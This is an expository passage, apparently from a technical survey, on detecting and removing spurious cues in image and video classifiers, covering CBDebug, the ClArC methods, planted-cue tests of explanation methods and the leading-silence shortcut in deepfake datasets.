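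CLIP isn't a neutral measure either, and its scores hardly differ between the autoencoders tested. Scoring randomly chosen groups of videos would show whether 0.68 is high. Without that baseline, the score is most useful for comparing autoencoders trained on the same model.

### What the probe uses and what the model uses

To find which entries matter, Dokme and Vishwanath ranked them by the size of their weights in the probe, set the top ones to zero, and measured accuracy again without retraining. The table shows the results for DINOv2 on SSv2.

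| Entries set to zero | Standard, top entries | Standard, random | With temporal loss, top entries | With temporal loss, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1% | 19.1% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 18.1% | 19.2% | 10.9% | 20.4% |
| 50 | 16.3% | 19.2% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| 100 | 17.4% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| 500 | 17.3% | 18.7% | 14.1% | 17.4% |

With the temporal loss, removing the top ten entries lowered the probe's score by 9.3 points, while removing ten random entries did not lower it. In the standard autoencoder, removing the top ten lowered the score by only 1.0 point. Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that temporal training concentrates the probe's evidence in a few identifiable entries, which would make debugging much easier.

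In the table's results for the temporal loss, removing 100 entries did less damage than removing ten. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute such reversals to entries with positive and negative weights that offset each other. Removing ten entries but not the ones that offset them unbalances the totals, and removing those too restores some of the balance. Part of the 9.3 points may therefore come from this imbalance rather than from lost evidence. Dokme and Vishwanath also chose the version of each autoencoder most affected by such deletions, so the figure is probably higher than for a typical version. The random entries are a weak control too, because ten out of 6,144 may include few that are ever important. A fairer comparison would use random entries that are active as often as the top ten.

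The experiment also tests a new classifier rather than DINOv2 itself. DINOv2 has no action labels, and Dokme and Vishwanath trained the probe on its features. Even if the probe relies on an entry for the table, a different classifier trained on the same features could rely on the hand. The bottleneck models don't have this problem because their own linear layer makes the prediction.

The probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the dictionary matches the model's own concepts. As a control, Dokme and Vishwanath trained an autoencoder with random, fixed dictionary directions $W_d$. Its reconstruction was much worse, but its probe reached 19.6% accuracy, almost the same as the 19.7% with learned directions.

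To test whether an existing video classifier uses an entry, a debugger would have to change the features inside that classifier and let its own upper layers $h$ produce the answer. Replacing $x$ with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ would be a mistake, because the standard autoencoder misses more than half of the variation in the features, and that loss alone could change the prediction. It is safer to subtract only the entry in question:

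$$\hat{y} = h(x - z_j d_j),$$

where $d_j$ is the entry's direction, the $j$-th column of $W_d$. Everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct then stays in place. Because of the flicker, the debugger should also subtract any other entries that represent the same thing in neighbouring frames.

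## Removing concepts an expert rejects, then retraining

Deleting a concept leaves the rest of a classifier unchanged, so *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) adds a second stage. After an expert rejects some of a bottleneck model's concepts, the paper's method, CBDebug (Concept Bottleneck Debugger), retrains the model to rely less on them. CBDebug works only on still images, and no video equivalent has turned up, though one may exist. *Automatic Concept Extraction for Concept Bottleneck-based Video Classification* (2022) builds bottleneck models for video, but evaluates them only by comparing their accuracy with that of ordinary classifiers and asking people which explanations they prefer.

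Enouen and Galhotra used two kinds of bottleneck. Post-hoc CBM scores a picture against phrases such as "beach" or "hooked beak". PIP-Net learns its own concepts and shows each one as a set of similar patches from the training pictures. One of their main test sets was Waterbirds, for telling waterbirds from landbirds. In its 4,795 training pictures, 95% of each kind appear against the matching background, water or land.

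### Why deletion is not enough

Deleting concepts can fail because the remaining concepts' scores still carry information about the deleted ones, a problem called leakage. It can also fail because the model relied so heavily on the deleted concepts that it has little else to use.

Post-hoc CBM is a clear example of the second problem. When people deleted the concepts they considered spurious on Waterbirds, Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy fell from 25.8% to 13.9%, while PIP-Net's rose from 71.9% to 74.4%. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the number of concepts explains the difference, since PIP-Net uses 100 to 200 and Post-hoc CBM only 10 to 30. In a hair-colour test, deletion lowered Post-hoc CBM's average accuracy from 76.2% to 19.9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels at random. This is probably because training had fitted the remaining weights to work together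 with the deleted ones.

Retraining on the same data after deleting a spurious concept can bring the cue back through a related concept. Before debugging, the top five concepts for "landbird" in one Post-hoc CBM included "forest" and "tree". After deletion and retraining on the same pictures, "bamboo" appeared in the top five. Nearly all landbirds in the training data were still shown on land, so any remaining concept that described land helped predict the label. Retraining therefore needs data in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

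### Turning rejected concepts into weights

CBDebug changes the data in three steps: label, reweight and augment. To label the data, it runs the model on every training picture and records the scores $v$ of the rejected concepts. The expert only has to reject "beach" once, because the model's scores indicate which pictures show a beach.

The second step, permutation weighting, breaks the link between these scores and the class $y$. CBDebug makes a copy of the list of pairs $(y, v)$ and shuffles the classes in it, so that the scores no longer predict the class. It then trains a small classifier to estimate the probability $\eta(y,v)$ that a pair comes from the shuffled list. Each picture's weight is the corresponding odds:

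$$u = \frac{\eta(y,v)}{1-\eta(y,v)}.$$

The original list contains a pair with probability $p(y,v)$ and the shuffled list with probability $p(y)\,p(v)$. If the two lists are equally long, a perfect classifier gives

$$\eta = \frac{p(y)\,p(v)}{p(y)\,p(v)+p(y,v)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \frac{p(y)\,p(v)}{p(y,v)}.$$

Combinations that are rarer than they would be by chance get a weight above 1, and common ones get a weight below 1.

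In an invented set of 1,000 video clips, half show a baseball throw and half show a violinist. The action has its usual background, a baseball field or a concert hall, in 95% of the clips, and the backgrounds are swapped in the other 5%.

| Combination | Clips | Share in the data | Share after shuffling | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw, field | 475 | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 250 |
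| Violin, hall | 475 | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 250 |
| Throw, hall | 25 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 10 | 250 |
| Violin, field | 25 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 10 | 250 |

All four combinations now count equally, so the background no longer helps to predict the action. But the 50 unusual clips carry half of the total weight. A common measure of how much data a weighted set is worth, the effective sample size, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i u_i\right)^2}{\sum_i u_i^2}.$$

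The effective sample size here is 190, so the 1,000 weighted clips provide about as much information as 190 equally weighted ones. If only 1% of the clips were unusual, each of those would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would fall to 40.

Such weights make training unstable. A network usually learns from small batches, and if 1% of clips are unusual, about half of all batches of 64 would contain none. In a batch with exactly one, that clip would carry 61% of the weight, so the network would alternate between ignoring the unusual clips and adapting to a single one. It could also memorise the few in the training set. Errors in $\eta$ also matter more for rare combinations. Estimating $\eta$ as 0.95 instead of 0.91 would raise the weight from 10 to 19.

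Enouen and Galhotra reduce these errors by averaging over five shuffles and by estimating each weight with a classifier that wasn't trained on that picture. They report the average weights for one randomly chosen user on Waterbirds. The last column shows what the formula would give if it used each picture's true background instead of the concept scores.

| Combination | Pictures | Average weight | Weight from true backgrounds |
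|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The actual weights correct only part of the bias. After weighting, land is the background for about 88% of the landbirds and 39% of the waterbirds. Without any link between bird and background, both figures would be 74%. The method can only make the class independent of the rejected concepts' scores, which describe the background imperfectly. Weighting also can't help with a combination that never occurs, since there are no examples to weight.

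### Supplying the rare combinations

The third step creates new combinations by editing pictures that probably show the usual one. CBDebug is more likely to edit pictures with lower weights. With PIP-Net, it pastes in patches that show rejected concepts. With Post-hoc CBM, it blends the picture with a generated image of a rejected concept, in a ratio of three to one. The label stays the same, so a picture of a waterbird on a lake is still labeled "waterbird" after CBDebug adds bamboo.

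CBDebug picks the rejected concept at random, so it may also blend a second lake into the picture of the waterbird. Waterbirds with lakes aren't a rare combination, though adding lakes to pictures of both classes may still make the cue less informative. Choosing a concept that rarely occurs with the picture's class would make better use of the edits.

### Results with human and automated feedback

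Six computer science students acted as the experts. MetaShift, the second dataset they worked on, shows cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor surroundings as the cue. The table gives worst-group accuracy. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that penalises a model for responding to rejected patches, doesn't apply to Post-hoc CBM.

| Treatment | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
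|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | | |
| Reweighting only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| Augmentation only | 75.5% | 55.6% | 25.9% | 86.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug beat deletion and ordinary retraining in all four columns and also raised average accuracy. The largest gain, 26.1 points for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, came from the weights, since augmentation alone had no effect there. That gain is also the least certain, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points across the six sessions. The other gains were between 4.8 and 7.5 points.

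PIP-Net did as well as it did partly because retraining changed the whole network, which could then learn new concepts. With Post-hoc CBM, Enouen and Galhotra refitted only the last layer, so the model could only use the phrases it already had.

They also compared CBDebug with two methods that need no expert. Just Train Twice gives more weight to examples that a first model got wrong, and Learning from Failure uses a deliberately biased model to find examples that contradict the cue. With PIP-Net, Learning from Failure reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift, while Just Train Twice didn't improve on the original model. Using the expert's feedback therefore gave results up to four points higher than the better automatic method. An expert can also keep a cue that will hold in practice, which an automatic method might suppress.

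The students had an easier task than someone debugging a model in practice. Enouen and Galhotra told them that possible spurious phrases had been added to Post-hoc CBM's list, and the tasks required no special knowledge. Yet two students who judged the same Post-hoc CBM agreed on only 51.4% of the concepts on Waterbirds and 44.8% on MetaShift. For PIP-Net's patches, they agreed on 97.9% on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift. People may find a patch easier to judge than a phrase, because the patch shows what the model responds to and the phrase might not describe it.

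For Post-hoc CBM, GPT-3.5-turbo then replaced the students. It was prompted to reject any concept that wasn't a physical attribute of the object and might correlate with the label because of biased data. This made two larger tests practical, on CelebA and ISIC. CelebA contains images of faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the cue. ISIC contains images of skin lesions, with cues such as rulers, ink marks and plasters. For ISIC, the table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that the model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one. Guessing would score 50%.

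| Treatment | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA | ISIC (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 84.5% | 8.7% | 39.3% |
| Deletion | 2.5% | 79.6% | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 38.0% | 83.0% | 22.2% | 37.7% |
| Reweighting only | 61.9% | 84.1% | 53.3% | 52.6% |
| CBDebug | 58.3% | 87.5% | 51.3% | 58.0% |

On Waterbirds, the automated feedback did at least as well as the students' feedback. The rule in the prompt suits these datasets, where the cue is usually something other than the object. It would suit action recognition less well, because water in a swimming video may be good evidence of the action even though it isn't an attribute of the swimmer. CelebA also shows a drawback, since average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On ISIC, CBDebug improved the ranking from worse than guessing to slightly better than guessing, which is still far from a usable diagnosis.

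### The concepts before and after

Enouen and Galhotra list the top five concepts of a Post-hoc CBM for each class. These are some of them.

| Class | Before | After ordinary retraining | After CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Olive crown, tree-clinging body, forest, olive upper tail, tree | Olive upper tail, bamboo, green primary colour, tree-clinging body, olive breast | Olive upper tail, iridescent bill, blue upper tail, olive crown, hawk-like body |
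| Cat | Curled tail, long whiskers, short whiskers, mouse, bookcase | Curled tail, long whiskers, short whiskers, bedroom, short dense fur | Long whiskers, short whiskers, slit pupils, bird, curled tail |

For landbirds, parts of the bird replaced the background phrases. For cats, ordinary retraining replaced "bookcase" with "bedroom", another indoor concept, while CBDebug left neither in the top five.

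A concept's name may not match what its score responds to. "Long whiskers" and "short whiskers" both count as evidence for a cat, so the two scores probably respond to whiskers of any length. "Olive upper tail" might respond partly to green leaves. On CelebA, the top concepts for dark hair changed from a list that began with "male face" to "dark color", "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house". The worst-group accuracy shows that this model relied less on gender, but few of its new concepts describe hair, so someone repeating the loop would have good reason to reject several.

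### Correcting a model without a bottleneck

Most video classifiers have no layer of named concepts. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2019) introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which works on the features of an ordinary network instead. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

ClArC needs examples with and without the cue. A program called SpRAy helps to find them by making a heatmap for each picture and grouping similar ones, so that pictures labelled for an unusual reason stand out. From these examples ClArC estimates the cue's direction $v$ in the features, much as TCAV does for a concept. Its projective version, P-ClArC, then replaces the features $a$ of every picture with

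$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z),$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is the average of the features without the cue. All pictures end up with the same amount of the cue, and retraining is optional. The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the cue to all pictures instead and continues training, so that the network learns that the cue is uninformative.

P-ClArC leaves other concepts unaffected only if their directions are all at right angles to $v$. If the directions for "lawn" and "throw" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, removing the lawn direction leaves only $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of a change along the throw direction. This resembles leakage between a bottleneck's scores, except that it weakens the concept the developer wants to keep.

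Later versions address this and other faults. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, leave the features alone and fine-tune the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the cue:

$$L_{\text{RR}} = \big(\nabla_a h(a)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

RR-ClArC can apply the penalty to one label at a time, which CBDebug can't do because it treats a rejected concept as wrong for the whole task. RR-ClArC also handles cues without a clear location, such as a picture's brightness. In the RR-ClArC experiments, the usual way of estimating $v$, with a linear classifier, often gave a poor direction. In one network, the classifier's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.6 with the average change the cue caused, compared with over 0.9 for a direction computed from the covariance between features and cue labels.

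*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) keeps the projection but applies it only when needed, for example when the model predicts a label known to have the problem. In the paper's example, a network recognises horses by the striped hurdles they jump over. Removing the hurdle direction from every picture would also weaken the stripes that identify a zebra. Conditional removal, called R-ClArC, reduced this kind of damage while keeping reliance on the cue low.

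Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, put such corrections into a repeatable cycle of finding a suspicious cue, labeling and locating it, correcting the model, and testing it again. They find cues with SpRAy or by looking at the pictures that most strongly activate a part of the network. With the second method, they found that a model estimating children's ages from hand X-rays used the letter "L" on a lead marker, a cue SpRAy had missed. The X-rays had been scaled so that all hands were about the same size, which made the marker look larger in those of small children.

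In one experiment, researchers corrected a skin-lesion classifier for three cues in turn by penalizing its sensitivity to the pixels that show the cue. They measured the share of the heatmap that fell on each cue, and the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, on pictures with the cue pasted in.

| Cue | Heatmap share, before → after | F1 with the cue added, before → after |
|---|---|---|
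| Skin marker | 18.4% → 14.6% | 61.3% → 62.0% |
| Plaster | 45.5% → 15.7% | 59.7% → 63.4% |
| Ruler | 24.2% → 8.5% | 60.5% → 64.0% |

Pahde and colleagues kept each penalty during later rounds to stop earlier cues from returning. The F1 score on ordinary pictures stayed at about 74%. The classifications improved much less than the heatmaps, partly because a pasted plaster can hide the lesion. When they instead added a written caption to one class during training, most corrections failed on the same type of network. They had fine-tuned only its last layers and concluded that this was not enough for the network to learn another strategy.

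*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends the cycle with a way to complete the labels. It estimates the cue's direction from a few known examples, uses that direction to find more pictures with the cue, and updates both the labels and the direction.

The methods differ mainly in what they change and in what someone has to provide.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| CBDebug | Training pictures and their weights, then the model | A bottleneck and a list of rejected concepts |
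| P-ClArC | One layer's features, for every input | Examples with and without the cue |
| R-ClArC | One layer's features, for some inputs | The same, and a rule for when to apply it |
| RR-ClArC | The loss during fine-tuning | Examples with and without the cue |
| Reveal to Revise, with a pixel penalty | The loss during fine-tuning | Examples of the cue and its location in each |

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, independently tested several corrections under hard conditions. Except for Follicles, a small medical dataset, each training set had 800 pictures, with only eight in each rare combination. The tests also included Group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups with the highest error, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). CFKD alters a picture just enough to change the model's prediction,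 and a teacher then judges whether the true label has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of the tests, in which every method that needs cue labels was given correct ones.

| Task and cue | No correction | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, watermark | 7.3% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
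| Blond hair, gender | 38.2% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancer, hospital's colour tint | 9.2% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Cancer, same cue linked to one class only | 42.1% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Follicle stage, follicle size | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine tests. Different methods did best on the two cancer tests, even though both use the same kind of pictures. CFKD needs no cue labels, but its teacher in these experiments was a model trained on unbiased data. A developer with a biased dataset wouldn't have such a model, so a person would have to be the teacher.

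Cue labels were a serious obstacle for the other methods. SpRAy produced usable labels in only five of the nine tests, sometimes only after a long search for settings. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC averaged 68.8% accuracy across groups on the follicle data, below the uncorrected model's 72.5%. Choosing settings was also unreliable, because most validation sets contained only two pictures of each rare combination.

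CBDebug takes its cue labels from the bottleneck's scores, which avoids separate labelling but makes the method depend on those scores. Its results on hair colour can't be compared with RR-ClArC's because Enouen and Galhotra used the full CelebA training set of 162,770 pictures and a different kind of model.

### What a video version would have to solve

Reweighting would be the easiest part to transfer, because it needs only labels and concept scores. DANCE, the concept bottleneck model for human actions, already scores scenes for every clip. A developer could reject the concept "tennis court", compute the weights and refit the last layer. They could then test the refitted model on clips with changed backgrounds.

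Permutation weighting would have trouble with many classes. If each of 400 actions had its own background in 95% of its clips, the usual clips would each get a weight of about 0.003 and the unusual ones about 20. The usual clips would then carry only 0.25% of the total weight, so the model would learn almost entirely from the remaining 5% of clips. In a collection the size of Kinetics, that 5% would be 12,000 clips, so at least 92% of the 159,600 unusual combinations of action and background would be missing. Real actions share backgrounds, which makes the problem smaller. A developer could also limit the weights, or reweight only groups of actions that the model confuses.

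A concept may also appear in only part of a clip. Suppose a baseball clip shows the field for one second and then a close-up of the player. The average score for "field" over the clip is low, so the clip looks like a throw in an unusual place and gets a high weight. But a model that responds to the strongest moment, as MoTIF does, can still use that second. In the invented dataset, if only 5% of the 475 ordinary baseball clips were misjudged this way, 24 clips with a field would join the 25 real exceptions, and nearly half of the "exceptions" would teach the model to rely on the field. The score used for the weights should therefore combine a clip's moments the same way the classifier does.

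Augmented video has to stay consistent from frame to frame. Patches pasted separately into each frame would flicker, and a patch fixed to the screen would look wrong when the camera moves. Tubelets would be a better source than image patches, but the program would still have to match the camera's movement and let people pass in front of the pasted material. Replacing the whole background, as Chung and colleagues did for their test clips, avoids some of these problems.

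Traces of editing, such as flicker or rough outlines, could become a new spurious cue. CBDebug edits the clips with low weights, so if one action has more of these clips than another, the traces will predict that action. A developer could prevent this by editing the same share of clips in every class. Some of those edits could put people on a background from another clip of the same class, so that edited clips don't always show an unusual place.

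Motion cues are the hardest to handle. Camera operators may follow a runner with a smooth pan but film a violinist from a tripod, so a model can learn to recognise running from the camera movement. A pan doesn't appear in any single image patch or in a list of objects and places. Someone would first need to define a concept that measures panning, for example from how the background moves between frames. The expert could then reject that concept, and reweighting would work as before.

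A program can create rare examples of this motion cue by stabilising a panning shot or adding a pan to a still one. In other cases, editing the motion would change the action. Playing a clip backwards turns opening a door into closing it, and slowing down a run may make it look like a walk. CBDebug keeps the old label after every edit, which is safe when the edit only affects the bamboo behind a waterbird. For motion, a person would have to check which edits leave the label correct.

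## Tests with known faults: do explanations reveal what a model relies on?

Corrections such as CBDebug and ClArC depend on a correct diagnosis of what the model relies on. With an ordinary model, a diagnosis is hard to check because nobody knows for certain which cues the model uses. Some researchers therefore plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the model has learned it, and test whether an explanation reveals it. An explanation can miss a cue that the model uses, which leaves the fault in place. It can also flag a cue that the model ignores, and a developer may then remove a harmless concept.

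### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran such a test on hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In one class of each dataset, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check that a model had learned the cue $c$, they added it to pictures the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the answer switched to the cue's class $j$:

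$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat{y}(x + c) = j \,\big|\, \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big).$$

They called a model faulty if this score exceeded 0.85, and normal if it stayed below 0.1 for every cue and class.

The first explanations they tested were heatmaps. They scored each tagged picture's heatmap by its similarity to an ideal one that marks only the tag. Identical images score 1, and two unrelated photographs score below 0.005.

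| Heatmap method | Hands, model uses the tag | Hands, model ignores it | Dogs, model uses the tag | Dogs, model ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps mark the tag almost as strongly when the model ignores it as when the model uses it. For the dogs, one method even gave the normal model the higher score. Some of the similarity may come from the blank areas, since the ideal heatmap is empty except for the tag, so any faint heatmap will resemble it. Even so, someone who saw the tag highlighted could not conclude that the model relied on it. For the blurred background, the faulty models scored only 0.13 to 0.35, so the heatmaps mostly missed this cue, which is hard to see.

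A debugger who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of such pictures don't reveal the fault. Their figures for the tag are less clear, because with three of the four methods the faulty and normal models' heatmaps did differ, with a similarity of only about 0.3 to 0.4, which the researchers regard as weak. But a debugger with only one model has no normal model to compare it with, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

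The second kind of explanation was TCAV. Given example pictures of the tag or the stripes, it detected the models' reliance on them, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It had trouble with the blur, even when it tested for the blur directly. When it tested only for the parts of the hand that a radiologist would check, such as the wrist and finger joints, its scores did not reliably differ between faulty and normal models. TCAV tests each concept separately, so reliance on a tag does not necessarily change the score for a wrist.

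The third kind of explanation ranks the training pictures by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged test picture, a faulty model's list contains more tagged training pictures, but the user has to pick a tagged picture and notice the pattern. These lists are commonly judged by the share of pictures from the correct class. That share was higher for the faulty models, which could make them look more trustworthy.

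### What users concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group received a warning about possible spurious cues and the other did not. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
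|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when they had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that users need to know the cue in advance.

Alternatively, the warning may have made TCAV users more suspicious in general without making them better at telling the models apart. It lowered their median ratings of both models by one point, and they rated the faulty model one point below the normal one with or without the warning. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, but the ratings of the normal model matter as much as those of the faulty one, because a person who distrusts every model will reject all the faulty ones without being able to tell which they are.

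In reply, the title of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) claims that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues. The paper compares explanations from models with and without a spurious cue, using a score that works for every type of explanation. A debugger still can't identify the cue just from a measurable difference between two models' explanations.

### Discovered concepts and known cues

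Concept discovery should help with unknown cues because nobody has to supply the examples. But ACE can only turn a cue into a concept if its segmentation step isolates that cue. In a brief test, Adebayo and colleagues ran this step on their pictures. It isolated the tag in 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

A more recent test gives better results. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, discover concepts by the same kind of factorisation as CRAFT and rank them by their role in the model's mistakes. For each mistake, the method takes the features $a$ and moves them a step in the direction that would correct the answer:

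$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L(h(a), y).$$

It then checks which concepts this step switches on or off. Suppose a baseball classifier misses 100 videos of throws. The lawn concept is active in 10 of these videos before the step and in 80 after it, an increase of 0.7. In 100 other videos that the model wrongly labels as baseball, the concept is active in 90 before the step and in 40 after it, a decrease of 0.5. The bias score is the average of 0.7 and 0.5, which is 0.6. A concept for the throw should change less, because the missed videos already contain a throw.

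Vitry and colleagues checked the ranking on Waterbirds, where the background is the known spurious cue. For concepts scoring above 0.55, background filled on average more than 80% of the most typical patches. Suppressing these concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. The ranking therefore identified concepts that the model used and that reduced its worst-group accuracy.

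The evidence on false alarms is weaker. It comes from coloured digits, where Vitry and colleagues also trained models on data with no link between colour and digit. No concept in these unbiased models scored above 0.7, but the threshold for calling a concept biased was 0.55, so some concepts could still have been false alarms. They also chose the threshold by looking at known cues, including the background in Waterbirds, so the Waterbirds result is somewhat optimistic.

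On CelebA, where the known cue for hair colour is gender, the concepts that Vitry and colleagues flagged correlated only slightly more with gender than the other concepts did (0.163 versus 0.124 on average). Many of the flagged patches showed the shape and length of hair. Vitry and colleagues explain that gender is spread over a whole face, so a method that cuts pictures into patches finds only local proxies for it. Suppressing the flagged concepts still raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. This might count as a failure, because no concept represented gender, or as a partial success, because the concepts led to a useful correction. The rule for scoring such cases should be set before anyone looks at the results.

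Newer benchmarks for sparse autoencoders mostly test whether the dictionary represents a concept, not whether a classifier uses it. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues built pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, so they knew which concept should change (*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, 2026). Matching a concept with several dictionary entries worked better than matching it with one. Deleting only the best-matching entry may therefore leave part of the cue behind.

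A planted-cue test should also include a random dictionary as a control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with parts frozen at random values came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones when a classifier used five dictionary entries to recognise a concept. This agrees with Dokme and Vishwanath's result for video features.

### The same model explained with different pictures

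False alarms can also come from the pictures used to produce an explanation. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, explained one scene classifier twice, once with pictures from the labelled collection ADE20k and once with pictures from another, Pascal. One of their methods predicts the classifier's answer from the objects in a picture and lists the objects with the largest weights.

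| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Cornfield | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | Seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | Microphone, book, paper |

Someone debugging the classifier with Pascal might suspect that it recognises cornfields by dogs. With ADE20k, they would be unlikely to suspect this, because only 0.5% of its pictures contain a dog, compared with 12% in Pascal. Nobody planted a cue in this classifier, so the experiment can't show which list of concepts is closer to the truth. But it shows that a listed concept may reflect the example pictures more than the model.

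TCAV depends on its examples too. For 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed one direction from ADE20k and another from Pascal. Both directions usually recognised the concept well, yet their cosine similarity averaged only 0.078. Two random directions in a 512-channel layer typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero. Many different directions can separate pictures with a dog from pictures without one, and some of them probably respond to the grass or living room around the dog. Another method, which labels individual channels, gave 60 of 123 channels very different labels depending on the collection. One channel was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

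Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend example pictures that resemble the model's training data. For debugging, a drawback is that such pictures also share the training data's spurious correlations. If every example of a throw shows a lawn, the direction for "throw" will partly be a direction for "lawn". It would be safer to use examples from the same source that show throws in several places, and to repeat the analysis with a second set.

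They also found that many concepts in explanations are harder to learn than the class they are meant to explain. One explanation, for example, described "bathroom" as a combination of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which are harder to recognise than a bathroom. A model is unlikely to recognise an easy class by first recognising harder concepts, so this kind of explanation may be wrong even if its concepts look sensible. People also miss more concepts when the list is longer. They recognised 71.7% of the concepts present in a picture when given 8 to look for, and 56.8% when given 32. They would probably miss a spurious concept far down a list of hundreds.

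### Thirty milliseconds of silence

Audio-visual deepfake data has a real fault that is harder to find than a tag. Deepfake detectors learn to tell real videos from videos with a synthetic face or voice. *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning* (Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fake clips in two widely used datasets begin with 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence, less than a single frame at 25 frames per second. A classifier that used only this silence had an AUROC of over 98%. Trimming the silence reduced its AUROC to about chance.

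Smeu and colleagues don't say how they first noticed the silence, but earlier research had studied a similar problem in audio. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) examined whether detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019, a collection of real and fake speech, judged recordings by the silence at the beginning and end. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) notes that the real recordings in that collection have the longer silences. ASVspoof would therefore mislead a detector that had learned from the video datasets to treat silence as a sign of a fake.

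According to *DeepFake Doctor* (2025), the silence in FakeAVCeleb, one of the two video datasets, occurs in every type of manipulation that involves fake audio, and a single program produced all the fake audio. The silence may therefore be an artifact of that program that looks like a general sign of fakeness in this dataset.

An explanation over time can expose this fault. When Smeu and colleagues scored each frame separately, a detector trained on real and fake clips marked the first frame as fake. If this happens in many clips, there is good reason to examine how the clips begin.

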